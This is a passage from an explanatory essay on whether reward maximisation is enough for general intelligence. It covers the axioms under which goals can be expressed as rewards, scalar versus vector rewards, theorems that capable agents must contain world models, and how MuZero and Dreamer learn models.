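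*Completeness* means that the goal ranks any two lotteries, either one above the other or both equally. A person who can't say whether a just outcome is better than, worse than or as good as a merciful one violates it. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally does not, because they have compared the two. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that evolution violates completeness too, since there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. That seems right about evolution, but it doesn't show that an individual grasshopper's preferences are incomplete.

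*Transitivity* excludes cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple violates it, and no assignment of numbers to the three could represent those preferences.

*Independence* means that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some third outcome C is better than the same coin toss between B and C. Goals with a limit on an average can violate it. Suppose a squirrel wants as much food as possible, provided that its average risk of being caught is no more than 5% a day (the numbers are invented):

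| Place | Food | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 10 | 8% |
| Hedge | 4 | 2% |
| Nest | 0 | 0% |

The hedge is better than the field, because the field exceeds the limit. Suppose the squirrel now tosses a coin each day and stays in the nest on heads. If it visits the field on tails, it averages 5 units of food at a risk of 4%, which is within the limit. If it visits the hedge instead, it averages 2 units. The field is now the better choice, although the nest was added to both options in the same way. The squirrel's best plan is to toss a coin between the field and the hedge, for an average of 7 units at a risk of exactly 5%. No reward can make this coin toss better than both places, because its value is the average of theirs. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example from constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some level.

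*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Consider a squirrel that gives survival absolute priority, where A is surviving with a nut, B is surviving without one, and C is being eaten. Any chance of C, however small, makes the lottery worse than B. When the chance is zero, the lottery is just A, which is better than B. No lottery between A and C is therefore exactly as good as B, so the squirrel's preferences violate continuity.

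The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new. Suppose the same experience *t* comes before either of two possible futures. The axiom requires that the difference in desirability between the futures is then multiplied by a factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on *t*. If γ(*t*) is 1, for instance, an agent facing two equally likely futures does not care which of them *t* delays. Together with the other four axioms, this gives every history a utility *u* that satisfies

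*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*)

which is the usual formula for the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

The corridor task violates this axiom. Let *D* be the utility of keeping left at the second door minus that of keeping right. If the robot kept left at the first door, the difference becomes γ(left) × *D*, which the designer wants to be positive. If it kept right, the difference becomes γ(right) × *D*, which the designer wants to be negative. Neither γ(left) nor γ(right) can be negative, so no value of *D* satisfies both requirements.

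The first four axioms guarantee that a reward exists, namely the change in utility that each new step brings, but calculating it can require the entire history. The fifth axiom ensures that the latest observation and action are enough. If a goal violates only the fifth, the designer can often fix the problem by adding memory to the state. Extra memory does not fix violations of the other axioms, such as incomparable outcomes or a limit on average risk.

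Bowling and colleagues also exclude by assumption one type of counterexample from the 2021 paper, in which a designer insists on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. No reward can express this requirement, because policies that differ only in that state lead to the same histories. This does not seem to be a failure of reward, since most people's goals concern what happens. Bowling and colleagues also point out that people's irrational choices do not refute the reward hypothesis, because a person can pursue a coherent goal badly.

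### One number or several?

Animals have to balance several objectives, such as avoiding hunger, thirst and pain and finding company. Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that maximising a weighted sum can miss some good compromises, and they conclude that reward should be a vector, with a separate number for each objective.

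Suppose a squirrel needs both food and water every day. A day in the field gives it 10 units of food and no water, a day at the stream gives 10 units of water and no food, and a day in the wood gives 4 of each. If the reward is a weighted sum, with weight *w* on food and 1 − *w* on water, the field scores 10*w*, the stream 10(1 − *w*), and the wood always 4. Whatever the weight, either the field or the stream scores at least 5, so maximising the sum never leads the squirrel to the wood, even though only the wood provides both food and water.

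A single number can represent this squirrel's goal if that number is not a weighted sum. If the reward at the end of the day is the smaller of the two totals, the wood earns 4 and the other places earn 0. Calculating that reward requires the state to include how much the squirrel has eaten and drunk so far, so the solution is again to add memory. But if the squirrel can store food and water, and cares about the smaller of its two long-run *averages*, no reward for single days can express its goal. Tossing a coin each day between the field and the stream then gives an average of 5 units of each, which is better than the 4 from the wood or the 0 from going to either the field or the stream every day. This goal therefore violates independence, for the same reason as the limit on risk.

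Hamidi and Deacon criticise the reward hypothesis but agree that having several drives isn't enough to refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their importance depends on circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. For example, a reward that depends on how hungry and how badly hurt an animal is can give pain priority at one moment and food at another. This answers Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. In Hamidi and Deacon's view, a single reward can't express drives that work as limits, such as gathering food within a "survival budget". They cite a 2022 proof by Miura that vector rewards can express strictly more tasks than single rewards. Bowling and colleagues note that the additional tasks all violate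 at least one of the axioms.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention absolute priorities, such as putting safety before everything else. These violate continuity, but in any one finite environment a large enough weight on safety will always outweigh the other objectives, because a finite number of policies has a smallest nonzero difference in safety. A new environment may have smaller differences and need a larger weight, so no single weight works in every environment.

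Their other main argument concerns goals that change. Suppose one path gives 3 units of food and 1 of water, and another gives 1 of food and 3 of water. With equal weights, both paths earn 4. If the squirrel becomes thirsty and water counts three times as much, the first path is worth 6 and the second 10. A squirrel that has recorded food and water separately can choose the second path at once, whereas one that has recorded only a total of 4 for each path has to learn again. Recording food and water separately therefore helps learning, but it doesn't require a vector *reward*. The squirrel can see and taste what it finds, so it can learn to predict food and water from its observations even if its reward is one number. It could then use a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the current goal as an input.

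Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and some use of language. They doubt that it accounts for the most sophisticated uses, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. But an agent that maximises long-term return already has a reason to preserve trust, because trust is useful later. They also note that games with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This makes such games harder to analyse but does not show that agents with single rewards lack social intelligence. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) allow that an agent trained on a single reward might develop several internal signals, and argue mainly that building them in is more practical.

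### The form and the meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics to organise these results. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form (syntax) but not in meaning (semantics). They suggest that in reinforcement learning, the reward numbers are a goal's form, and the resulting preference between policies is its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the goal is the same.

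Some seemingly harmless changes to a reward function alter the goal it expresses. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might add a small reward for each day on which she beats the previous day's time. She could then earn the most reward by alternating slower and faster days. To preserve the original goal, she also needs a matching penalty for each day on which she gets slower. By a known theorem, the general condition is that each added reward must equal the change in some score assigned to the states, so that leaving a state and returning to it earns no net added reward.

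The distinction also explains why goals combine more easily than behaviours. Abel and Ho describe a rat with a big cheese ahead of it and a small cheese on either side, one blue and one pink. The best path to the big and blue cheeses bends to one side, and the best path to the big and pink cheeses bends to the other. Averaging the two paths gives a straight line to the big cheese that misses both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a new path. The same difficulty affects attempts to combine learned skills.

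Two goals with the same meaning can differ in how much work they make for the agent. Abel and Ho compare eating out less with cooking at home more, which leads to much the same behaviour but is easier to plan for, because one can start by choosing a dish instead of listing restaurants to avoid. They compare formal goal languages in the same way. Markov rewards can express less than some alternatives, such as temporal logic, which can specify the order of events. But Markov rewards work well with dynamic programming, the efficient step-by-step method behind many planning and learning algorithms.

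### Why this settles little about abilities

A goal can be impossible to express as a Markov reward and still require almost no ability. A robot that always keeps left completes the corridor task perfectly without memory, since only whoever calculates the reward has to remember what happened at the first door. In the T-maze, by contrast, the reward is Markov if the state includes the cue, but an agent that sees the cue only once needs some form of memory.

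Most of these results do not refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because it does not require every goal to have a reward function. They are a stronger objection to the claim that reward explains *human* abilities if people have goals that violate the axioms and some of their abilities specifically serve those goals.

The results also can't be used to distinguish between agents that behave alike. If a squirrel that plans its route and one that looks up its actions in a table choose the same action after every history, they receive the same expected return under every reward function, including vector rewards and rewards that depend on the whole history. A designer can reward the planner more only if planning changes what it does. To show that high reward requires a world model, for example, one would have to prove that no agent without such a model could choose the same actions. Abel and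 colleagues set aside the effect of reward on learning, and leave to future work whether reward can induce the right "attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

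## Does high reward require a model of the world?

Suppose an agent has two buttons, and in every state the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0, whatever happens next. The optimal policy is always to press left, regardless of how the buttons affect the rest of the world. This policy contains no information about the transition probabilities, and the agent doesn't need to know them. An agent can therefore maximise a reward without a world model, however large or complicated the environment is.

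Silver and colleagues' claim is about most rewards, so one such case does not refute it. But they would need to say which features of a task make a world model necessary.

An older theorem doesn't show that every task requires a model, although its wording suggests it does. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control, argued that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof shows only that a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as a model, so even always pressing the left button would count as one. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes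 complaints that the definitions are loose and that the proof doesn't clearly establish the headline claim. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) gives a repaired version, which shows that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. The model in this interpretation need not match the true environment, so the result is about how we may describe an agent and leaves open what the agent has learned.

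### What a single policy reveals

A reward that depends on which state the agent reaches requires more information about the environment than the buttons do. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They imagine an observer who knows the reward function, considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *m*ⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. If the reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that favours one policy into an environment that favours another. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments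 to 1/*m*ⁿ of the original set, which amounts to exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information.

A deterministic policy for 20 states and 5 actions takes about 46 bits to specify. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits are too few to record the answer to one yes-or-no question about each. An optimal policy for one reward contains some information about the world, but far too little to reconstruct it.

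A single good choice puts only a bound on a probability, but a series of good choices between changing alternatives can determine it exactly. The squirrel can eat scraps worth 4 in its nest or travel to the oak, where it finds nuts worth 11 with probability *p* each time it forages. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is better than the scraps whenever *p* is above about 0.06. An observer who sees the squirrel set off learns only that *p* is above this threshold, and the squirrel itself needs to know nothing more precise. But if someone gradually increases the value of the scraps, and the squirrel always makes the best choice straight away, it will start staying at home when the scraps are worth more than 9. The observer can calculate from this switching point that *p* is ½.

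### How goals turn into bets

Richens and colleagues use the same idea to prove that any agent that is good at enough different goals must have a world model. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and a way to get from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state and has a goal-conditioned policy, which always chooses the same action for the same goal and history. There is no reward function, since the agent either achieves its goal or fails.

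The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these to achieve in order, and its depth *n* is the length of the list. The agent may also be able to choose between several lists. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

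The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable, where δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible robot achieves a goal 60% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at that goal at least 54% of the time.

The proof works by giving the agent goals that are really bets. Suppose the squirrel can return to the oak as often as it likes, and an observer wants to find out *p* from its behaviour. The observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

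- chirp first, then forage 10 times and find nuts *at most* 4 times;
- flick its tail first, then forage 10 times and find nuts *more than* 4 times.

The first action commits the squirrel to one side of the bet, and after that it can only keep going back to the oak. If *p* is ½, the chance of at most 4 successes is 0.38 and the chance of more than 4 is 0.62, so a competent squirrel flicks its tail. If the observer changes the limit from 4 to 5, the odds reverse and the squirrel should chirp. A squirrel with a δ of 0.1 has to make the same choices, because the worse side would give it only about 60% of the best possible chance, and it needs at least 90%.

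The observer raises the limit from 0 to 10 and notes where the first action changes, which gives the median number of successes, 5. The procedure estimates *p* as (5 − ½)/10 = 0.45. More attempts give a better estimate, and repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete set of transition probabilities.

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, with one item for the opening action and two for each attempt. For a true probability *P* and an estimate *P̂*, Richens and colleagues prove that

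|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require competence at goals of depth about 5,600. Raising the failure rate δ from 0.1 to 0.9 only triples the bound, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it keeps to that failure rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

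Long goals are essential to the result. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must achieve in the next step, even though its policy places no limit on any single transition probability. Such a goal only requires the agent to know which action is most likely to lead to the desired states. A squirrel choosing between an oak and a beech only needs to know that the oak is the better bet, not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. The bets in the main proof compare two outcomes of the *same* action, which a one-step goal can't do.

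### Reading a model from behaviour

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.17 for the agents with the least experience and 0.07 for those with the most. With goals of depth 100, the errors were 0.16 and 0.03.

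Deeper questions barely helped with the inexperienced agents, presumably because the procedure was already recovering the agents' own mistaken estimates. Across agents, the error was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04. This held even though the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, since each one failed completely at some goals.

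Each agent in the experiment had learned an explicit model and used it to plan, although the procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents develop world models spontaneously. A model-free agent equally good at the same goals would have to give similar answers, but the experiment did not include one.

The theorem also uses "world model" in a weak sense. As Richens and colleagues make clear, it shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right first action for every bet would qualify. The test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts, each combination has about 50 bets, so the table would have about 100,000 entries. An agent with limited memory would do better to store the 2,000 probabilities and work out each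 bet when it came up. This is a good reason to expect explicit models in real agents, but it would not apply to an agent with unlimited storage.

The paper's conclusion that there is "no model-free path to general agents" is compatible with training a policy directly, without a separate component for predictions. The theorem implies that if the training succeeds, the policy itself will contain the predictions.

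It also limits a famous argument for doing without world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can look at its surroundings and react instead of consulting an internal copy. This works as long as the agent can correct itself as it goes. In the bets, the squirrel has to commit before it sees how the foraging turns out, so looking around will not help.

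### From many goals to one reward

Silver and colleagues' claim is about an agent with a single reward, while the theorem assumes an agent that can pursue many goals on request. The pebble collector has only one goal, so we can't give it the goal of winning a bet on the tides. Its behaviour may reveal only inequalities, as the squirrel's choice between the trip and the scraps does.

We can close part of this gap by moving the goals into the environment. A single reward function can cover many goals if the environment displays a new goal at the start of each episode and gives a reward of 1 when the agent achieves it. The displayed goal is part of the state, so an ordinary policy for this environment is also a goal-conditioned policy, and a high return means a high average rate of success.

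The original theorem requires competence at every goal used in its proof. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version that requires only competence on average and also covers agents that choose partly at random. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. An agent that picks the wrong side with probability *w* wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6*w*, so it falls short of the best possible result by a fraction 0.75*w*. If its average shortfall on such bets is 3%, it picks the wrong side only 4% of the time. When a bet is nearly even, the wrong choice barely lowers the chance of winning, so a good average is little evidence of what the agent knows.

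A single reward can therefore require a world model, provided that the environment keeps testing the agent's predictions. It is much less clear that rich natural environments do this thoroughly enough. If a type of goal comes up once in 1,000 episodes, an agent that always fails at it loses on average at most 0.1% of the available successes when the other goals are all achievable. The loss is somewhat larger when the other goals are hard.

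Richens and colleagues suggest that simple either-or navigation problems, where one mistake could be fatal, might have been enough to make animals develop world models, without any special role for social life or scarce food. But their proof uses goals such as finding nuts *at most* four times out of ten, which would benefit few animals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler bets are enough, such as a choice between one success and three failures in a row. The success is the better bet if its probability is above about 0.32, and other combinations give other thresholds. These bets are less contrived, but an animal would still gain little from a run of failures.

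Discounting creates another difficulty, because the goals in the theorem have no deadline but a discounted return penalises delay. Fifty attempts take around 100 steps if each return to the oak takes one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the end is worth less than 0.00003 at the beginning, so an agent with anything else to do would have almost no reason to become good at the task. With a factor of 0.99, the same reward is worth 0.37. The accuracy of the model needed for high reward therefore depends partly on the discount factor.

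### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when part of the state is hidden, as it is in most real environments. Cifuentes proves that a similar theorem holds for δ below ½, even if the agent sees nothing, as long as its goals refer to the true states of the world. The agent only has to choose the right side of the bet, and for that it needs to know just the probability it is betting on. It can then wander at random, because it will eventually forage at the oak often enough, whether or not it notices. The limit is ½ because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its side wins half the time, and its choices reveal nothing about the probability.

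The result no longer holds if the goals refer to what the agent *observes*, because an optimal agent may then contain no information about the hidden world. For instance, if every state looks the same, the agent has nothing to predict. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if speed mattered, since random wandering would no longer be optimal.

Nayebi instead asks the agent to bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Simple bets show only which outcome is more likely. Someone who bets on rain behaves the same way whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, the observer has to let them choose between betting on rain and entering lotteries with known odds.

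Even the simple bets show that memory is necessary. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that doesn't distinguish between them must get at least one wrong. The two cues in the T-maze lead to such histories. It is not very surprising that agents need to predict well if their tasks consist of predictions. Nayebi accepts that the conclusion depends on the tasks, since no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions on which it is never tested.

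In all these proofs, the observer changes the agent's goal and watches how its behaviour changes. Animals rarely receive such explicit goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a setting closer to the pebble collector's, in which the agent observes only its own trajectory, without a label for its task or surroundings. Anything this agent knows about the particular world it is in must be in its memory, and an observer needs further assumptions to decode the local dynamics from that memory.

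### Competence in some places only

The theorem implies that an agent with any failure rate below 1 must have a nearly perfect model if it can maintain that rate on long enough goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that many imperfect agents can't meet this condition. If an agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone and is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal depth at which it exceeds that rate. Small errors add up, so an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of success at each stage of a task has only 37% of the best possible chance of completing 100 independent stages.

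They therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well at bets about a transition, its policy determines an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, however badly it does elsewhere. Their bound on the error has one part that shrinks as 1/*n* and another that depends on δ and does not shrink. For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the bound is about 0.04, compared with 0.07 from the earlier formula. But the observer must already have the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, to check which transitions the agent handles well.

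Lu and colleagues tried this in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent reliably fetched the key and reached the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent behaved erratically and often went in circles. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour would count as competent. An observer who judges by behaviour alone might mistake this false model for the real world.

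On this evidence, high reward requires at most a model of the parts of the world that affect the reward. A pebble collector whose beaches flood twice a day has to predict the tides to some extent, but it can be completely wrong about birds, which don't affect its reward.

### One reward in many environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) contains a result that is closer in form to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because it keeps the objective fixed and changes the environment. An agent makes a single decision to maximise a utility, which may be a reward. Someone intervenes in the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value or adding noise to it, and the agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. If it still makes nearly optimal decisions after every such intervention, and after random mixtures of them, its policy determines an approximate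 causal model of everything that influences the utility. For optimal agents the model is exact, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments.

Their example is a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment, which may have cured some diseases and caused side effects. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

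The proof again uses switching points. The observer mixes interventions in different proportions to find the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. This can work only if the best decision depends on the environment, which Richens and Everitt explicitly assume. Their assumption excludes the two-button example, because pressing left is best in every environment.

A more serious restriction for the present question is that the theorem assumes the agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that affects the utility. This is true of classifying an image or assessing a risk, but not of Markov decision processes, the standard problem in reinforcement learning, where actions affect later states. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove the restriction, which mainly simplifies the proofs, but for now the theorem that comes closest to the claim about a single reward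 does not cover this problem.

A causal model also contains more than the transition probabilities. Suppose a squirrel's branches are always wet and slippery at the same time. A table of transition probabilities can predict both conditions perfectly without showing whether the water makes the branches slippery. The squirrel can use this table to plan for any goal in its usual surroundings. If a gardener starts spraying the tree, the squirrel needs to know whether water makes the branches slippery. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

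Richens and Everitt connect their theorem to Silver and colleagues' proposal. An agent that has learned a causal model to maximise one reward could use it for any other objective in the same environment, which might explain how a narrow objective leads to general competence. But they warn that needing a model doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn one from a simple reward signal. If the squirrel has only observed wet and slippery branches together, its experience fits more than one causal model. Even if its reward depends heavily on which model is right, it can't find out without an intervention or some further assumption.

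## What trains a world model, reward or prediction?

Even when an agent's experience contains enough information for a world model, the agent needs a learning rule to build one. The rule can change the agent so that it gets more reward, train it to predict the reward it gets, or ignore reward and train it to predict its next observation. Anyone who says that reward is enough to produce a world model has to say which of these they mean, because an agent that learns to believe whatever brings more reward may end up with false beliefs.

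### The camper and the spider

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, a blog post with the same title as Glukhov's later critique, Steve Byrnes (2021) imagines redesigning the human brain. Whenever something very bad happens, the new learning rule adjusts every connection to make a repeat less likely in similar situations. A scuttling noise wakes Ned, a test subject camping in the outback, and he opens his eyes to see a very large spider coming straight at him. The rule makes Ned less keen on camping, as the designer intended. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and it makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

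More experience might correct these mistakes, depending on what the reward measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spider Ned fails to notice has a 10% chance of biting him, that a bite reduces his reward by 20 units, and that noticing the spider lets him escape. Failing to notice a spider then loses him 2 units on average. If the fright of seeing one loses him 1 unit, he gets more reward by noticing it, and enough experience should teach him to keep his eyes open. If the fright loses him 3 units, he gets the most reward by becoming unable to see spiders.

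Ned can raise his reward by perceiving less because the reward depends partly on what he perceives. If it depended only on bites, noticing spiders would never lower it. Ned's spider detector could be counted as part of the environment, since in reinforcement learning the environment calculates the reward. But then reward no longer trains the detector, and something else has to explain how it became accurate.

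Byrnes takes his remedy from Abram Demski, who divides a learner into an instrumental part, which learns to get more reward, and an epistemic part, which learns to be accurate. Demski applies this to actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the return. Suppose the critic expects a return of −2 and the agent gets −10. The actor becomes less likely to repeat the action, and the critic lowers its prediction towards −10. The critic learns from reward, but bad results make it more pessimistic, so it does not tend towards wishful thinking. Byrnes sees a similar division in brains. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward signals, seem to do almost no learning.

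He also argues that even the parts that choose actions may need different rewards. A young songbird has to learn to sing and to divide its time between practising and looking for food. To improve the song, the reward should be higher the better the song sounds. But a bird that sings badly needs the most practice, so practising should be more rewarding the worse the song sounds. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve this, since a slow learner would find practice unrewarding just when it has to persist. According to Byrnes, songbirds evolved so that two parts of the brain receive different signals.

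In principle, a single reward could do the same job. If the return covers the bird's whole life, and singing well eventually wins it a mate, the later reward justifies the early practice. But the bird would have to practise for a long time before it had any evidence that practice was worthwhile. The agents in the T-maze had the same trouble when they failed to learn that a detour at the first step is rewarded 250 steps later. So one return can express the songbird's goal, but an animal can hardly learn to achieve that goal from the return alone.

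### Extra signals from experience

Silver and colleagues partly anticipated this kind of objection. They consider whether reward carries too little information to learn from, and answer that an effective agent "may make use of additional experiential signals" to increase its future reward. Their examples include predictions of observations, which a model-based agent uses for planning, and the behaviour of other agents. They also allow an agent to pursue subgoals such as learning a model, and say in a footnote that its internal reward may differ from the goal its designer had in mind.

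This reply is consistent with the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Accurate predictions help an agent get reward however it learned to make them, so the ability to predict still serves reward. The framework also contains the data needed to learn prediction, because every history includes observations, and the agent could have tried to predict each one before it arrived. But the reply weakens the conjecture that learning from reward will produce the abilities. If an agent's world model learns from errors in predicting observations, reward is only one of the signals that trained the agent.

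Byrnes expected to hear that a system with several components would still be a reinforcement learner. He was willing to accept this, but said the paper had not given him that impression. His main complaint was that Silver and colleagues do not clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If they mean that evolution maximises reward, he finds their claim trivial, since evolution obviously produced perception and language. If they mean learning within a lifetime from one reward signal, he thinks the claim is mostly false of animals.

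Silver and colleagues also argue that prediction alone can't be enough, because it gives an agent no basis for choosing actions. An agent that predicted the tides perfectly would still have no reason to collect pebbles. Both sides can therefore agree that a capable agent needs reward to choose its actions, but they disagree about how it gets its knowledge of the world.

### Models that predict only what affects reward

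Four well-known systems differ in how much of this knowledge their designers supplied. The last system in the table plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

| System | World model | Planning procedure | What trains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Supplied: the rules of the game | Supplied: tree search | Nothing, since it is fixed |
| MuZero | Learned | Supplied: tree search | Predicting rewards, values and the search's choices |
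| Dreamer | Learned | Supplied: practice in imagined episodes | Reconstructing observations, and predicting rewards and its own internal codes |
| Sokoban agent | No separate model | None supplied | Getting more reward and predicting the return |

AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, so it doesn't need to learn a world model. Before each move it uses the rules to simulate many possible continuations, running more simulations for promising moves. This search is guided by a policy that suggests moves and a value function that estimates the result, and training on wins and losses improves both. AlphaZero's success is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn from reward to judge positions in a game whose rules it has, but not that it can learn the rules that way.

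Its successor MuZero keeps the search but has to learn the model, as He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) explain in *What model does MuZero learn?*. MuZero encodes the current state as a list of numbers. A learned function takes this code and an action and computes a new code, which stands for the next state. During training, MuZero runs this function for 5 or 10 steps, using actions from a real episode. At each step, it has to use the code to predict the reward that followed, the value (the real rewards over the next few steps plus an estimate from the search), and how often the search tried each move.

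Nothing in this training checks whether a code describes the next state correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the transition itself "has no explicit target". MuZero's model learns to predict reward rather than to get more of it, so it doesn't have Ned's problem. But it can ignore anything that doesn't affect the three predictions.

The theory behind such models is the principle of value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. Take a set of policies and a set of functions *v* that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for every policy and every *v* in these sets, it gives the correct expected value of

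*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)

where *r* is the next reward and *s*′ the next state. Suppose a squirrel leaps from its nest and the wind carries it to the left branch or the right branch, with probability ½ each. Foraging is worth 10 on either branch. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaping and then foraging is worth 9. A model in which the squirrel always lands on the left also gives 9, so it is wrong about the wind but right about the value.

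A second policy is to leap and then sleep. Sleeping is worth 2 on the left branch, where owls can see the squirrel, and 6 on the right. The true value of this policy is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, but the wrong model gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The model that was good enough for a squirrel that only forages therefore fails when the squirrel might also sleep. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models pass the test, until only the one with the true transition probabilities is left. The theorem about general agents had the same pattern, with goals in place of policies.

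*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relates MuZero to a version of this standard in which the model must give each policy in the set its true value. According to He et al., a simplified form of MuZero's training loss puts an upper limit on how far a model falls short of this standard. The set must include every deterministic policy to guarantee optimal planning, but MuZero trains on the much smaller set of policies it has followed.

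He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with the actual rewards. Over a few steps of the agent's usual behaviour, the predictions were almost perfect. The errors grew with the number of steps, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training, and were larger for actions the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate estimates of how well the policies that the same agents learned later would perform. If a model's predictions don't show that a policy is better, the search has little chance of finding it.

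In another test, the researchers removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all moves alike, and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. This search failed completely with the learned model in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It had some success in the pole task but did much worse than a search that used the true rules. When the policy network guided the search again, planning with the learned model did somewhat better than the policy network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues suggest that the guidance helps partly by keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

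These failures may be due as much to the data as to the training signal. A model trained to reconstruct the screen from the same episodes would also have had few examples of unusual actions. He and colleagues suspect that such a model would generalise better when data is scarce, but did not test one.

### Models that predict observations

Dreamer does learn to reconstruct its observations. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version. One network compresses each observation into a code, and another predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions. The codes must contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. A separate actor learns to increase the return by practising in imagined sequences of 16 steps, while a critic estimates the rewards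 beyond them. Training the actor doesn't change the world model, so Dreamer follows Demski's division quite closely.

Dreamer performed well on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The hardest was finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires obtaining 12 items in sequence, with few rewards, in episodes of up to 36,000 steps. Every Dreamer agent found diamonds within 100 million steps of training, without human examples.

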